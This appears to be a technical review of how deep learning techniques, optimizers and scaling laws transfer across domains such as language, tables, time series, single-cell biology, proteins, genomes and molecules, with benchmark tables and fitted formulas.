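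Shampoo, an older method, keeps running averages L of GGᵀ and R of GᵀG, where G is the gradient matrix, and uses the update L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4). Without the averaging, this update also equals UVᵀ. SOAP, a descendant of Shampoo, runs AdamW in the coordinate system given by the eigenvectors of L and R (*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, 2025).

These methods usually learn more from each step, but the steps cost more. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) compares them on language models of three sizes:

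| | AdamW | Muon | SOAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, 124 million parameters | 3.370 | 3.313 | 3.305 |
| Loss, 350 million parameters | 3.040 | 2.998 | 2.983 |
| Loss, 760 million parameters | 2.847 | 2.806 | 2.791 |
| Time per step at the largest size (AdamW = 1) | 1 | 1.15 | 2.31 |
| Optimizer memory at the largest size (AdamW = 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

Muon and SOAP also have an advantage over AdamW per step outside language. *Optimization Benchmark for Diffusion Models on Dynamical Systems* (2025) reports that both reached a final loss 18 per cent lower than AdamW's after the same number of steps. Each pass through the data took 1.45 times as long with Muon as with AdamW, and 1.72 times as long with SOAP. Their advantage was therefore much smaller when measured by running time, though some remained.

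*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares Muon and AdamW on two small language models and two Vision Transformers. Muon had a lower test loss in all 20 comparisons with equal data. With equal training time, Muon did better on images but AdamW did better on text. Muon's calculations took up more than half of the training time in this implementation, so faster code could change the result. Muon was also more sensitive to its settings. This is consistent with its large drop in the AlgoPerf benchmark when one configuration had to be used for every workload.

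The size of Muon's advantage on large language models is still in dispute. Wen and colleagues found only a small speedup over a well-tuned AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, and suggest that some larger claims came partly from unusually short training runs. But *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW on models with several billion parameters trained on trillions of tokens. Their advantage was clearest with large batches, up to 100 million tokens, where AdamW's results got worse. Muon and SOAP seem to help most with large batches, much as Adam overtakes SGD when batches grow.

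### Carrying learning rates to larger models

Trying many learning rates on a large model takes a lot of compute, so researchers would like to tune a small model and reuse its settings. With ordinary training this often fails because the best learning rate changes with the network's width (the number of entries in its internal vectors).

A unit in a neural network adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight. One Adam step changes every weight by about the learning rate, η. These changes tend to push the sum in the same direction, so the output changes in proportion to η × n. If the network's width grows from 256 to 1,024, the same η has about four times the effect, so η for that unit's layer should be divided by four. Maximal update parametrization (μP) is a set of such rules for learning rates, initial weights and the output layer, meant to keep the effect of each step about the same at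 any width.

The rules for carrying a learning rate over to a wider network depend on the optimizer, because SGD's steps grow with the gradient and Adam's mostly don't. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) tested SGD and AdamW under a simple version of μP, on text models that combine attention with layers that keep a running summary. SGD needed a learning rate at least 100 times higher than AdamW's, and its best loss in the main comparison was still 46 per cent higher. The wider network also did worse than the narrower one at every SGD learning rate in the original search. For one of the designs, a search at higher rates reversed this, with the wider network reaching a loss of 5.004 and the narrower one 5.067. The original search had made extra width look harmful because it covered too small a range of rates. SGD's best learning rate still didn't carry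 over exactly, since it was higher for the wider network.

The argument for μP doesn't depend on the kind of data, so it should apply to images or proteins as well as text, although these experiments don't test that. But it covers only width. The best settings also depend on batch size and the length of training, and both usually change when a method moves to a new domain. Controlling scale inside the network may reduce the need for retuning. SimbaV2, which fixes the length of its weight vectors and rescales rewards to a standard range, used the same hyperparameters on all 57 of its control tasks.

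## Which deep learning techniques failed to transfer, and why?

Many techniques that work in their inventors' experiments fail to beat a good baseline elsewhere. This can happen even without a change of domain. When other researchers retested proposed changes to the transformer on ordinary language tasks, most brought no clear gain. In other domains, deep networks have done worse than decision trees on tabular data, than linear models in forecasting, and than simple averages in predicting how cells respond to genetic changes. Researchers later reversed some of these results by changing the pretraining data or the tokenization.

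### Changes to the transformer

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt more than 40 published modifications in a single codebase. Their unmodified transformer had 223 million parameters. They pretrained every version on the same web text, almost always with the same settings, and fine-tuned it on language understanding, summarisation and question answering. They also trained each version from scratch on translation. Most modifications didn't help. These are some of the results:

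| Version | Pretraining loss | Language understanding (SuperGLUE) | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified transformer | 1.838 | 71.66 | 26.62 |
| SwiGLU (a gated activation function) | 1.789 | 76.00 | 27.02 |
| RMSNorm | 1.821 | 75.45 | 27.14 |
| GELU (a smooth activation function) | 1.838 | 75.79 | 26.47 |
| Transparent attention (extra links between layers) | 1.874 | 54.31 | 26.80 |
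| Dynamic convolution in place of attention | 2.047 | 58.30 | 17.03 |

Transparent attention slightly improved translation but made language understanding much worse, so a test on translation alone would have been misleading. GELU raised the language understanding score by four points without changing the loss, and some of that gain may be due to chance.

Most of the modifications that helped either made small changes, such as a new activation function, or added parameters or computation. Others had been invented in the same codebase used to test them, which suggests that success depends partly on implementation details. Mistakes in rebuilding the methods are a less likely explanation for the failures. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied said it was correct.

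Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with 19 newer modifications and a larger model (1.2 billion parameters). Their baseline already included SwiGLU and RMSNorm, so the new modifications had to beat a stronger model. Zhao and colleagues divided the usual 5 per cent significance threshold by 19 to allow for the number of comparisons. At that threshold, two modifications were significantly better than the baseline, five were significantly worse and twelve were indistinguishable from it.

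Softpick performed best, raising average accuracy on the twelve language benchmarks by 0.9 points. It subtracts 1/n from each attention weight, where n is the number of tokens, and sets negative results to zero, so attention can still focus on one token. For example, three tokens with weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 get new weights of 0.33, 0 and 0.

Sigmoid attention, the change that raised the loss by 2.4 per cent but lowered downstream scores by 16 points, makes such focus harder. It converts each score separately to a number between 0 and 1, then divides by n, the number of tokens. For the same three tokens, whose scores were 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.29, 0.24 and 0.17. No weight can exceed 1/n, which is less than 0.1 per cent for the 1,024-token texts in this experiment. The model did worst on LAMBADA, a test that often requires finding one particular earlier word, where its accuracy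 fell from 42 per cent to nearly zero. Part of the failure may come from dividing by n rather than from sigmoid attention in general.

HybridNorm, the other significant improvement, normalizes the output of part of each layer instead of the input. This arrangement can make activations grow with depth. HybridNorm worked with 24 layers but failed in the 28-layer, 3-billion-parameter model, where all three runs broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500.

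Results were more favourable for seven other candidates that Zhao and colleagues trained at 3 billion parameters, including Softpick. All seven had scored above the baseline at the smaller size, and all seven beat the larger baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. The larger baseline was run only once, so an unlucky run would have made all seven look better, but the gaps are several times the standard deviation between baseline runs at the smaller size (0.21 points). Several modifications that failed the strict test probably help a little. The smaller experiment was a poor guide to which would help most, since Softpick fell from first place to sixth.

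The share of failures depends on the choice of methods as well as the lack of individual tuning. Zhao and colleagues picked the 19 modifications by hand, and they tested only a simplified version of one, HyperConnections, because their code couldn't support the full design.

### Tables and time series

Deep networks had unusual difficulty with tables, such as medical records with one row per patient and one column per measurement. The usual baseline is boosted trees, a large set of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) compared the two on 45 datasets, with about 10,000 training rows in the main tests. Trees still performed better, even after an extensive search for good network settings.

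One reason is that each column of a table has its own meaning. A tree splits the data on one column at a time, while an ordinary network starts by mixing all the columns together. When Grinsztajn and colleagues mixed the columns together at random before training, the trees no longer outperformed the networks. Trees were also better at ignoring useless columns and at learning abrupt changes, such as a risk that jumps at a certain age.

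TabPFN, a transformer for tables, reversed the result on small datasets. Its developers pretrained it on millions of artificial tables. It takes a whole training table as input and predicts the missing labels without further training. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller et al., 2025) reported that, on classification datasets with up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest earlier methods tuned for four hours. The transformer could therefore work on tables, but it needed a different kind of pretraining and an attention pattern designed for rows and columns.

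In forecasting, *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared several specialised transformers with one-layer linear models, which predict each future value as a weighted sum of past values. The linear models did better on nine datasets, often by a wide margin. On exchange rates, shuffling the past values hardly changed the transformers' errors, so the transformers made little use of their order.

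Those transformers generally used one time step as a token, and a single temperature or price carries little information. *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* (2022) describes PatchTST, which instead groups successive values of one variable into patches, much as the Vision Transformer groups pixels. PatchTST generally outperformed the linear models. *A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting* (2023) introduced Google's TimesFM, which combined patches with pretraining on a large collection of time series. On datasets not used in its training, TimesFM performed almost as well as models trained on each one.

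### Predicting how cells respond to genetic changes

A gene's expression is the amount of RNA a cell makes from it. In a perturbation experiment, biologists turn a gene up or down and measure how the expression of other genes changes. They can't test every gene and combination of genes in every cell type, so researchers want to predict the results. Single-cell foundation models such as scGPT and scFoundation apply the language-model approach to this problem by pretraining transformers on expression data from millions of cells.

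Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five of these models and two other deep learning systems. In one experiment, the models had to predict what happens when two genes are turned up together. Their training data included all 100 single-gene changes and 62 pairs, and the test used another 62 pairs. The simple baseline was

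expression with A and B = expression with A + expression with B − expression in untreated cells.

A simple formula predicts the effect of making changes A and B together by adding their separate effects. If a gene's expression (on a logarithmic scale) is 2.0 in untreated cells, 2.5 with A and 1.8 with B, the formula predicts 2.3 with both. It uses no data on pairs, yet every deep learning model tested had a substantially larger error. The formula can't predict interactions, in which the combined effect differs from this sum, but none of the models found interactions better than a baseline that always predicted no change from untreated cells.

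Another experiment involved genes that the models had never seen perturbed. Here the linear baseline was

Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b,

where Y contains the expression of every measured gene under every perturbation. Each row of G describes a measured gene, each row of P describes a perturbed gene, W is a fitted matrix and b is the average expression across the training perturbations. No deep learning model consistently beat this formula, or even b alone.

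The version of the linear model that consistently performed best took P from perturbation experiments in a different type of cell. Pretraining on ordinary, unperturbed cells gave only a small benefit over random vectors. Pretraining could therefore help, but the large collections of cell data mostly lacked the information the task needed.

### Did the tests measure the right thing?

Most genes barely respond to a typical perturbation, so an average error over all genes can hide the changes that matter. Suppose 20 of 1,000 genes change by 1 unit, and measurement noise adds 0.1 to each gene's expected squared error. Predicting no change gives a total expected squared error of 120, and a perfect prediction gives 100. A model that gets all 20 changes right but is wrong by 0.15 on each of the other 980 genes scores about 122, slightly worse than predicting no change.

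*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* argues that flaws of this kind explain most of the negative results. It tests, across 14 datasets, whether each of 13 metrics distinguishes good predictions from uninformative ones. On the metrics that did, deep learning beat the average and the linear baseline, and sometimes the additive formula for pairs. *Diversity by Design* (2025) adds that training on ordinary squared error pushes models towards the same prediction for every perturbation, and that giving more weight to the genes that matter improves the models.

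The metric can't explain everything, though, because Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues got the same overall result for pairs when they scored only the genes that changed most. Some simple baselines also look better than they are. *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines* (Sun, Zhu and Chen) found that a majority vote for each gene had an accuracy of 0.62 to 0.80 on curated benchmarks, but that its accuracy collapsed on unfiltered data.

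Dataset size also matters. *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction* (Cole, Huizing and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 600 models. On the dataset of gene pairs, it too found little benefit from foundation models. On a larger dataset, with about 2,000 perturbations in each of four cell lines, some representations of genes were much better than others. The best came from known interactions between genes or proteins and from written descriptions of genes. In one cell line, the best representation closed 77 per cent of the gap between predicting the average and the estimated limit set by experimental error. Models pretrained on cell data, including scGPT, also beat a simple statistical representation, but by less.

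Cole and colleagues got these results with a simple predictor that averages the measured responses to the most similar genes. Simple versions of latent diffusion and flow matching did no better with the same gene representations. The test scored only the average response of the cells, so it did not measure the main strength of these methods, which is representing a range of outcomes.

Later comparisons still find that models are weak at predicting responses in new cell types. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods and several baselines on 25 datasets and found that no method worked consistently across cell types. scGPT's predictions moved closer to the population average the longer it trained.

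A 2026 contest run by the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, tested the same ability. Teams had to predict the effects of 300 perturbations in three unfamiliar cell lines. According to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), the five best teams all started from measured responses in other cells and adjusted them. The second-placed team, two independent researchers, used public data and no pretrained foundation model. The third-placed team had a foundation model trained on more than 37 million cells, but combined its output with existing measurements. Leading models' predictions were also too similar across cell lines, with similarities of 0.77 to 0.89, against 0.55 in real experiments.

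### Causes of failure

The best evidence for a cause of failure is that the result changes when researchers remove it. Six causes have some support of this kind:

| Cause | Case that supports it | Result of removing the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Weak baseline | scGPT on unseen perturbations | Its advantage disappeared against a working linear model |
| Missing retuning | Muon on the AlgoPerf workloads | Its speed score roughly doubled |
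| Too little data | Vision Transformers trained only on ImageNet | They overtook ResNets when trained on far more images |
| Mismatched inductive bias | Ordinary networks on tables | Trees lost their lead once the columns had no separate meaning |
| Wrong unit of tokenization | Transformers in forecasting | Patches made them competitive |
| Metric that misses the goal | Predicting responses to perturbations | Deep learning beat simple baselines on other metrics |

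A weak baseline makes a method look successful before anyone tries it elsewhere. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues noticed that the linear model in scGPT's original evaluation appeared to predict no change for every unseen perturbation. The developers of these models also compared them with CPA, a system that was never designed for unseen perturbations.

It is harder to say how often techniques fail because they weren't retuned. Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two improved on its first result, and the best loss was 2.265, compared with 2.182 for the standard transformer. They argue that a useful modification shouldn't need much tuning. That seems too strict for optimizers, given how much Muon gained. Retuning may also be the wrong remedy. Batch normalization in reinforcement learning, for example, needed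 a new way of computing its averages.

Lack of data and a mismatched inductive bias are hard to separate as causes of failure, because a model with enough data can learn what its design leaves out. The data don't have to come from the task itself. TabPFN learned useful assumptions about real tables from artificial ones. Fine-tuning can also fail when the dataset is small. Cole and colleagues fine-tuned a small cell model in two ways, and one improved its predictions while the other made them worse.

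A poor metric can also hide a failure. Sigmoid attention looked almost harmless when judged by its loss, and some protein models get worse at useful tasks as they grow. The training objective can be poor too. *scDEBART* attributes the weak results in cell biology to training models to predict how active each gene is instead of how much that activity changes.

A method can fail to transfer for several reasons at once. Single-cell models had weak early baselines, small perturbation datasets and disputed metrics, so their poor results don't show that transformers are unsuitable for cell data.

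### Failures that nobody reports

Researchers have more reason to publish a successful transfer than a failed one, so the literature probably makes methods look more general than they are. Chance makes this worse, because even if none of Zhao and colleagues' 19 modifications had any real effect, separate tests at the 5 per cent level would have a 62 per cent chance of finding at least one apparent difference (1 − 0.95¹⁹). Zhao and colleagues could correct for this because they knew how many tests they had run, but readers can't when 19 laboratories each try one method and only those that find a difference publish.

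Retests such as Narang and colleagues' only partly solve the problem. They start from published methods, so they measure how many reported successes hold up but don't cover ideas that people tried and abandoned. The bias can also favor negative results once a field becomes popular, because a simple formula beating a famous model is then newsworthy. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues list several similar benchmarks that appeared after their preprint.

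Public contests record more of the failures because every team faces the same test and the organisers see the weak entries too. More than 1,200 teams submitted results to Arc Institute's first Virtual Cell Challenge, in 2025. The institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that the models did not yet consistently beat naive baselines on all metrics. But contests can reward methods that exploit the scoring rule. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that the organisers scored that year's contest on six metrics because a narrow score encourages teams to optimise for the metric instead of the biology.

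## Do language-model scaling recipes hold for proteins, genomes and molecules?

Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate a model's loss to its parameters, data and training compute. Language researchers use them to decide how to divide compute between model size and data. Researchers in biology and chemistry have since trained hundreds of models to see whether these formulas fit proteins, DNA and molecules. The same kind of formula usually fits, and each compute budget has a best model size. But the best split between model size and data varies a lot, even between studies of the same kind of data, and a lower loss often brings little practical benefit.

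### The formula and the best split

Let N be the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A common formula for the loss is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the data grow. Researchers fit the constants E, A, B, α and β to the results of many training runs. Training compute C is about 6ND, so with fixed compute, a larger model trains on fewer tokens.

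Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models*, show how the best split follows from this formula. Replace D with C/(6N) and set the derivative with respect to N to zero. The result is

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

At the optimum, then, a 1 per cent increase in parameters lowers the loss by as much as a 1 per cent increase in tokens. Solving for N and D gives

N ∝ C^a and D ∝ C^b, with a = β/(α + β) and b = α/(α + β).

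If α equals β, both exponents are 0.5, and parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. If α is smaller than β, the loss falls more slowly with model size than with data, so the model has to grow faster than the data to keep the two sides equal.

Two scaling laws for language models are the usual reference points. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the optimal model size grows with compute to the power a = 0.73, and the amount of training data to the power b = 0.27, as cited in *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (Balaji, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2026). In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both exponents were close to 0.5, with about 20 training tokens per parameter. This is known as the Chinchilla law, after the model they trained with it. Switching to this recipe made language-model training more efficient.

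### Equal-compute experiments

The most common way to find the exponents is to compare models that use the same amount of compute:

1. Choose a budget, such as 10²⁰ FLOP.
2. Train models of several sizes, giving each one C/(6N) tokens. With this budget, a model with 100 million parameters gets 167 billion tokens, one with 1 billion gets 17 billion, and one with 10 billion gets 1.7 billion.
3. Plot the final loss against model size. The curve is U-shaped, because the smallest models have too little capacity and the largest see too little data. The lowest point is the best size.
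4. Repeat this for other budgets and fit a power law through the lowest points.

The bottom of the U is often shallow, so its exact position is hard to measure. Researchers usually fit a parabola to find it, and *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports that this introduces systematic biases.

### Proteins

In *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained more than 300 transformers with 3.5 million to 10.7 billion parameters. Large masked models overfitted when trained repeatedly on the usual protein database, so they added proteins from environmental samples, for a total of 194 billion amino acids. They ran equal-compute experiments at seven budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ FLOP, separately for next-token and masked prediction.

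| Scaling law | a (parameters) | b (tokens) | Growth with 100 times more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, Kaplan | 0.73 | 0.27 | 29 times the parameters, 3.5 times the tokens |
| Language, Chinchilla | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | 10 times the parameters, 10 times the tokens |
| Proteins, next-token prediction | 0.578 | 0.422 | 14 times the parameters, 7 times the tokens |
| Proteins, masked prediction | 0.776 | 0.230 | 36 times the parameters, 3 times the tokens |

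The scaling law for next-token protein models is fairly close to Chinchilla's. The law for masked protein models is closer to Kaplan's, possibly because masked models learn more from each sequence and so need less extra data.

The exponents describe how fast the best model size grows with compute, but not what that size is at a given budget. At 10²¹ FLOP, Cheng and colleagues' formulas give 1.7 billion parameters and about 52 amino acids per parameter for next-token prediction, and 1.2 billion parameters and about 112 amino acids per parameter for masked prediction. The Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter would give 2.9 billion parameters in both cases. For next-token prediction, this error would have little effect, because Cheng and colleagues found that making a model up to 80 per cent too large, or 40 per cent too small, changed the loss by only about 0.01. For masked prediction,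 the model would be more than twice the best size.

Cheng and colleagues tested their scaling law by training a masked model with 10.7 billion parameters on the same compute as the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2. Their model did better on seven of eight tasks, though it was also trained on different data. They then used the same compute to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on about four times as many tokens, including repeats. Its perplexity on unfamiliar proteins was 10.33, only slightly worse than the larger model's 10.21, which suggests that the optimum is shallow. Most laboratories would probably prefer the smaller model because it needs much less compute to run.

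Serrano, Ciudad and Molina (2024), in *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?*, got almost the reverse result for masked models, with exponents of 0.27 for parameters and 0.71 for tokens. They found that training loss levelled off at about 2.4 for every model, equivalent to guessing evenly among 11 amino acids. A model with 35 million parameters had a perplexity of 11.43 on held-out proteins, close to the 10.98 of the largest ESM-2 model, which has 15 billion parameters. They concluded that language scaling laws do not transfer to proteins.

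However, their exponents are weak evidence. Serrano and colleagues lacked the resources for equal-compute experiments, trained on at most 20.8 billion amino acids and obtained implausible constants from a second fit. They judged the fits uninformative. The plateau may be partly a slow decline seen over a narrow range. In Cheng and colleagues' fit, 100 times more compute lowers the loss by only about 12 per cent for next-token models and 14 per cent for masked ones.

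Later work has applied scaling laws to sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The company Profluent used compute-optimal scaling laws to design ProGen3, a family of generative protein models. *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins* reports that the largest model has 46 billion parameters and was trained on 1.5 trillion amino acids. *Investigation of Scaling Laws for Encoder-Decoder Protein Language Models* covers more than 90 models that use one network to read the input and another to produce the output. Sparse versions consistently benefited more from extra compute than ordinary ones, so this language-modelling technique transferred well to proteins. Making the two networks very unequal in size could speed up training but sometimes made it unstable.

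Language-model scaling recipes assume that compute is the main limit. For paired antibody sequences, the limit is the amount of data, so *Data-optimal scaling of paired antibody language models* proposes a separate scaling law.

### Genomes

DNA has only four letters, called nucleotides, so one nucleotide carries far less information than a word piece. This difference matters for any scaling rule stated in tokens. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) describes 988 language models that divide text into tokens of different lengths. The best number of parameters grew in proportion to the bytes of text, not the number of tokens, so the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter depends on the tokenizer even in language.

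Genomes are also very long. Attention takes too much compute for sequences of a million nucleotides, so DNA models often use other architectures. Evo, which has 7 billion parameters, uses StripedHyena, which combines attention with long convolutions. Evo 2, which covers all domains of life, uses a newer version, StripedHyena2.

Shah, Li and colleagues (2026) compared their own architecture, dnaHNet, with StripedHyena2 and a transformer. They trained over 100 models with up to 1 billion parameters on DNA from bacteria and other prokaryotes, using budgets from 4 × 10¹⁸ to 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Perplexity fell in proportion to C^−0.06 for dnaHNet, C^−0.04 for StripedHyena2 and C^−0.01 for the transformer, where C is training compute. The transformer, the standard architecture for language, therefore improved least with extra compute. If these trends held, 100 times more compute would lower perplexity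 by 24 per cent for dnaHNet, 17 per cent for StripedHyena2 and 5 per cent for the transformer.

dnaHNet learns its own tokens. A small network reads the nucleotides and tends to place a boundary where neighbouring vectors differ sharply. The main network then processes one vector per chunk. Two rounds of grouping, with target ratios of 3 and 2, make the sequence about six times shorter, which reduces the number of attention scores 36-fold. The first target comes from biology, since three nucleotides encode one amino acid, and the learned boundaries inside genes do follow this pattern of three.

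The idea came from a language model called H-Net, but Shah and colleagues had to adapt it. They raised the share of parameters outside the main network from 15 to 30 per cent because DNA has more complicated local patterns than text. They also weakened the penalty for missing the target chunk length.

At 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the best dnaHNet model had 218 million parameters and trained on 140 billion nucleotides, or about 640 per parameter. The best StripedHyena2 model had 166 million parameters and trained on 68 billion nucleotides, or about 410 per parameter. Chinchilla's ratio for language models is 20 tokens per parameter. The small size of nucleotide tokens explains only part of the difference, because dnaHNet's data still came to more than 100 chunks per parameter even when counted in chunks of grouped nucleotides.

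StripedHyena2 would need about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to match dnaHNet at 8 × 10¹⁹, a compute-equivalent gain of 3.75. The gain depends on scale, since dnaHNet's lead in perplexity grew from 0.078 at 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to 0.118 at 6 × 10¹⁹. The estimate of 3.75 is an extrapolation, because no StripedHyena2 model in the comparison used 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. It also may not apply to the very long sequences StripedHyena2 was meant for, because the training sequences had at most 8,192 nucleotides. At equal compute, dnaHNet also predicted the effects of mutations and the importance of bacterial genes better than StripedHyena2.

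### Molecules

Chemists can write a molecule as a line of text. In the most common notation, SMILES, ethanol is CCO. A transformer can learn to predict the next symbol, as it would in a sentence.

Balaji and colleagues trained models with 0.5 million to 1 billion parameters and fitted exponents of a = 0.69 for parameters and b = 0.31 for tokens, close to Kaplan's law. Their compute budgets ran from 3 × 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, mostly far below those used for proteins. As the budget grew, the best ratio fell from about 80 tokens per parameter to about 3. Training at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 still gave a loss within 1 per cent of the fitted optimum at every budget, so a recipe can work well in a new domain even when its exponents are wrong.

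Xu and colleagues trained 300 models on molecules written in five notations, with up to 650 million parameters and 3 billion tokens. Their formula also fitted well, but the constants were very different. For SMILES, α was 0.017 and β was 0.43, which gives an exponent a of about 0.96. With 100 times more compute, their formula gives 84 times the parameters and hardly any more tokens, whereas Balaji and colleagues' law gives 24 times the parameters and four times the tokens. The two studies used different molecules and fitting methods. An α so close to zero is also hard to estimate, because the model-size term barely changes and is easy to confuse with the constant E.

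The meaning of a loss also depends on the notation used to write molecules. A molecule takes about 155 tokens in SELFIES notation and 47 in SMILES. Each SELFIES token is easier to predict, but the loss for the whole molecule is higher, so Balaji and colleagues compared models by loss per molecule.

For particle physics, *Predict before you train* (2026) reports exponents in the other direction, 0.21 for parameters and 0.79 for data. Some of the variation between domains probably comes from the data. But published exponents also differ within domains, between Kaplan and Chinchilla for language, Cheng and Serrano for proteins, and Balaji and Xu for molecules. Differences this large make it risky to treat an exponent as a fixed property of proteins or chemistry.

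### Lower loss without better drug candidates

Many molecular models are meant to design compounds with particular properties, and scaling barely improved this ability in a study by Balaji and colleagues. They fine-tuned each of their models with reinforcement learning, using a program that scored the proposed molecules. Between the models with 5 million and 1 billion parameters, pretraining compute increased about 40,000-fold and the loss fell from 54.1 to 45.0 bits per molecule, but the total score on 22 design tasks rose only from 16.45 to 16.68. Results on a test of predicted binding to five proteins were also almost flat.

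The larger models had learned more chemistry, since a linear formula predicted molecular properties more accurately from their internal vectors, and accuracy kept improving up to 1 billion parameters. Design performance may have stayed flat because the tasks didn't require that knowledge. Each task allowed 10,000 calls to the scoring program, so a small model that proposed valid and varied molecules could find good ones by trial and error. Balaji and colleagues also point out that chemical libraries mostly contain molecules that people can make, so training on them teaches a model the rules of notation more than what molecules do in the body.

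Common tests of generated molecules are even less informative. Xu and colleagues' smallest model had 1 million parameters, yet after one pass through 100 million tokens, 94 per cent of the molecules it generated were valid and almost all were new. The team therefore measured how well fine-tuned models predicted molecular properties. Larger models made steadily smaller errors on three physical properties, including solubility. On a toxicity test, several versions did best at 16 million parameters and worse at larger sizes. Whether larger models do better in chemistry depends on the task, and a scaling law for the loss is not enough to predict where they will.

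### Why larger protein models can be worse at judging mutations

A protein model can estimate whether a mutation is harmful without any training on experimental results. The usual score is

log p(mutated amino acid) − log p(original amino acid),

where the model supplies the probabilities. A strongly negative score suggests damage, because evolution has probably removed similar variants. ProteinGym, a benchmark of laboratory experiments, tests how well such scores rank real mutations by their effect on fitness, meaning how well the protein works.

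Larger protein language models have a lower training loss but often do worse on ProteinGym, a benchmark for protein fitness prediction. *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ESM-2 does better with 650 million parameters than with 3 or 15 billion, and that ProGen3 does better with 1 or 3 billion than with 10 or 46 billion. Pascal Notin, one of ProteinGym's developers, concluded in a 2025 essay that performance levels off after about 1 billion parameters and falls after about 5 billion. The best methods also use related sequences and protein structures, and some are far smaller.

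Hou and colleagues attribute the decline to the models' confidence. Suppose a model gives the original amino acid at some position a probability of 99 per cent and divides the rest equally among the other 19. Every mutation at that position then scores about −7.5. If the model gives all 20 amino acids the same probability, every mutation scores 0. A model that does either of these at nearly every position can't separate harmful mutations from harmless ones. Small models tend to spread probability evenly, while large models tend to concentrate it on the original amino acid, because a lower training loss means higher probabilities for natural sequences.

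The 150-million-parameter version of ESM-2 predicted the effects of mutations in PTEN, a protein that suppresses tumours, better than the smallest and largest versions. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.55 with measured effects on cell growth, compared with less than 0.3 for the other two. In experiments, about 20 per cent of PTEN mutations are harmful. The smallest model scored most mutations near zero, and the largest gave most of them strongly negative scores. The 150-million-parameter model separated them into two groups, as the experiments did.

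Across 154 experiments, predictions were best when the model gave the original amino acids an average probability of about 30 per cent. ESM-2 models of all sizes did about equally well in that range, so size itself was not the problem. The models' predictions best matched how much each position varies among related proteins when the probabilities were moderate. Predictions got worse at high probabilities, but models trained only on the relatives of one protein did not show the same decline.

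More training on natural sequences may also fail to help for other reasons. *Protein Language Models* points out that scaling up assumes the databases represent protein fitness accurately. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) found that predictions improved as databases grew, but not steadily. Alex Carlin argues in a blog post that ProteinGym's average also hides differences, because the benchmark combines experiments on binding, growth and other quite different properties.

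### What larger protein models do better

Hou and colleagues note that this decline needn't occur after fine-tuning on measured mutation effects, because the model can then predict fitness directly instead of relying on the probability of the original sequence. The ProGen3 results support this. In computer and laboratory tests, larger models gained more from fine-tuning on laboratory data, both in predicting fitness and in generating sequences.

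In laboratory tests of proteins designed by ProGen3 models of different sizes, larger models generated viable proteins from a much wider range of protein families. This is compatible with the ProteinGym results because ranking mutations requires fine distinctions between near-identical versions of one protein, while generating varied proteins requires knowledge of many families, including rare ones. For ranking mutations without fine-tuning, a ProGen3 model with 1 or 3 billion parameters is the better choice. For exploring unusual protein families, the 46-billion-parameter model may be worth the extra compute.

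## Can better algorithms make up for scarce scientific data?

Compute-optimal recipes assume that a laboratory can always get more training data. In biology and chemistry, new data often require slow, expensive experiments. Better algorithms can make up for part of the shortage. In recent language experiments, they matched the results of training on roughly two to five times as much text, usually by using far more compute. Fewer studies have tested this on proteins, and the clearest improvements there came from adding sequences or laboratory measurements.

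### Saving compute and saving data

Better algorithms can reduce the computation or the number of examples needed to reach the same loss, but compute-equivalent gain measures only the savings in computation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise defines efficiency as needing less compute for the same performance and treats data as a separate input.

The difference matters most when data run short. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted the usual scaling formula to small language models that saw each token once:

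L = 1.35 + 205/N^0.283 + 16,597/D^0.435,

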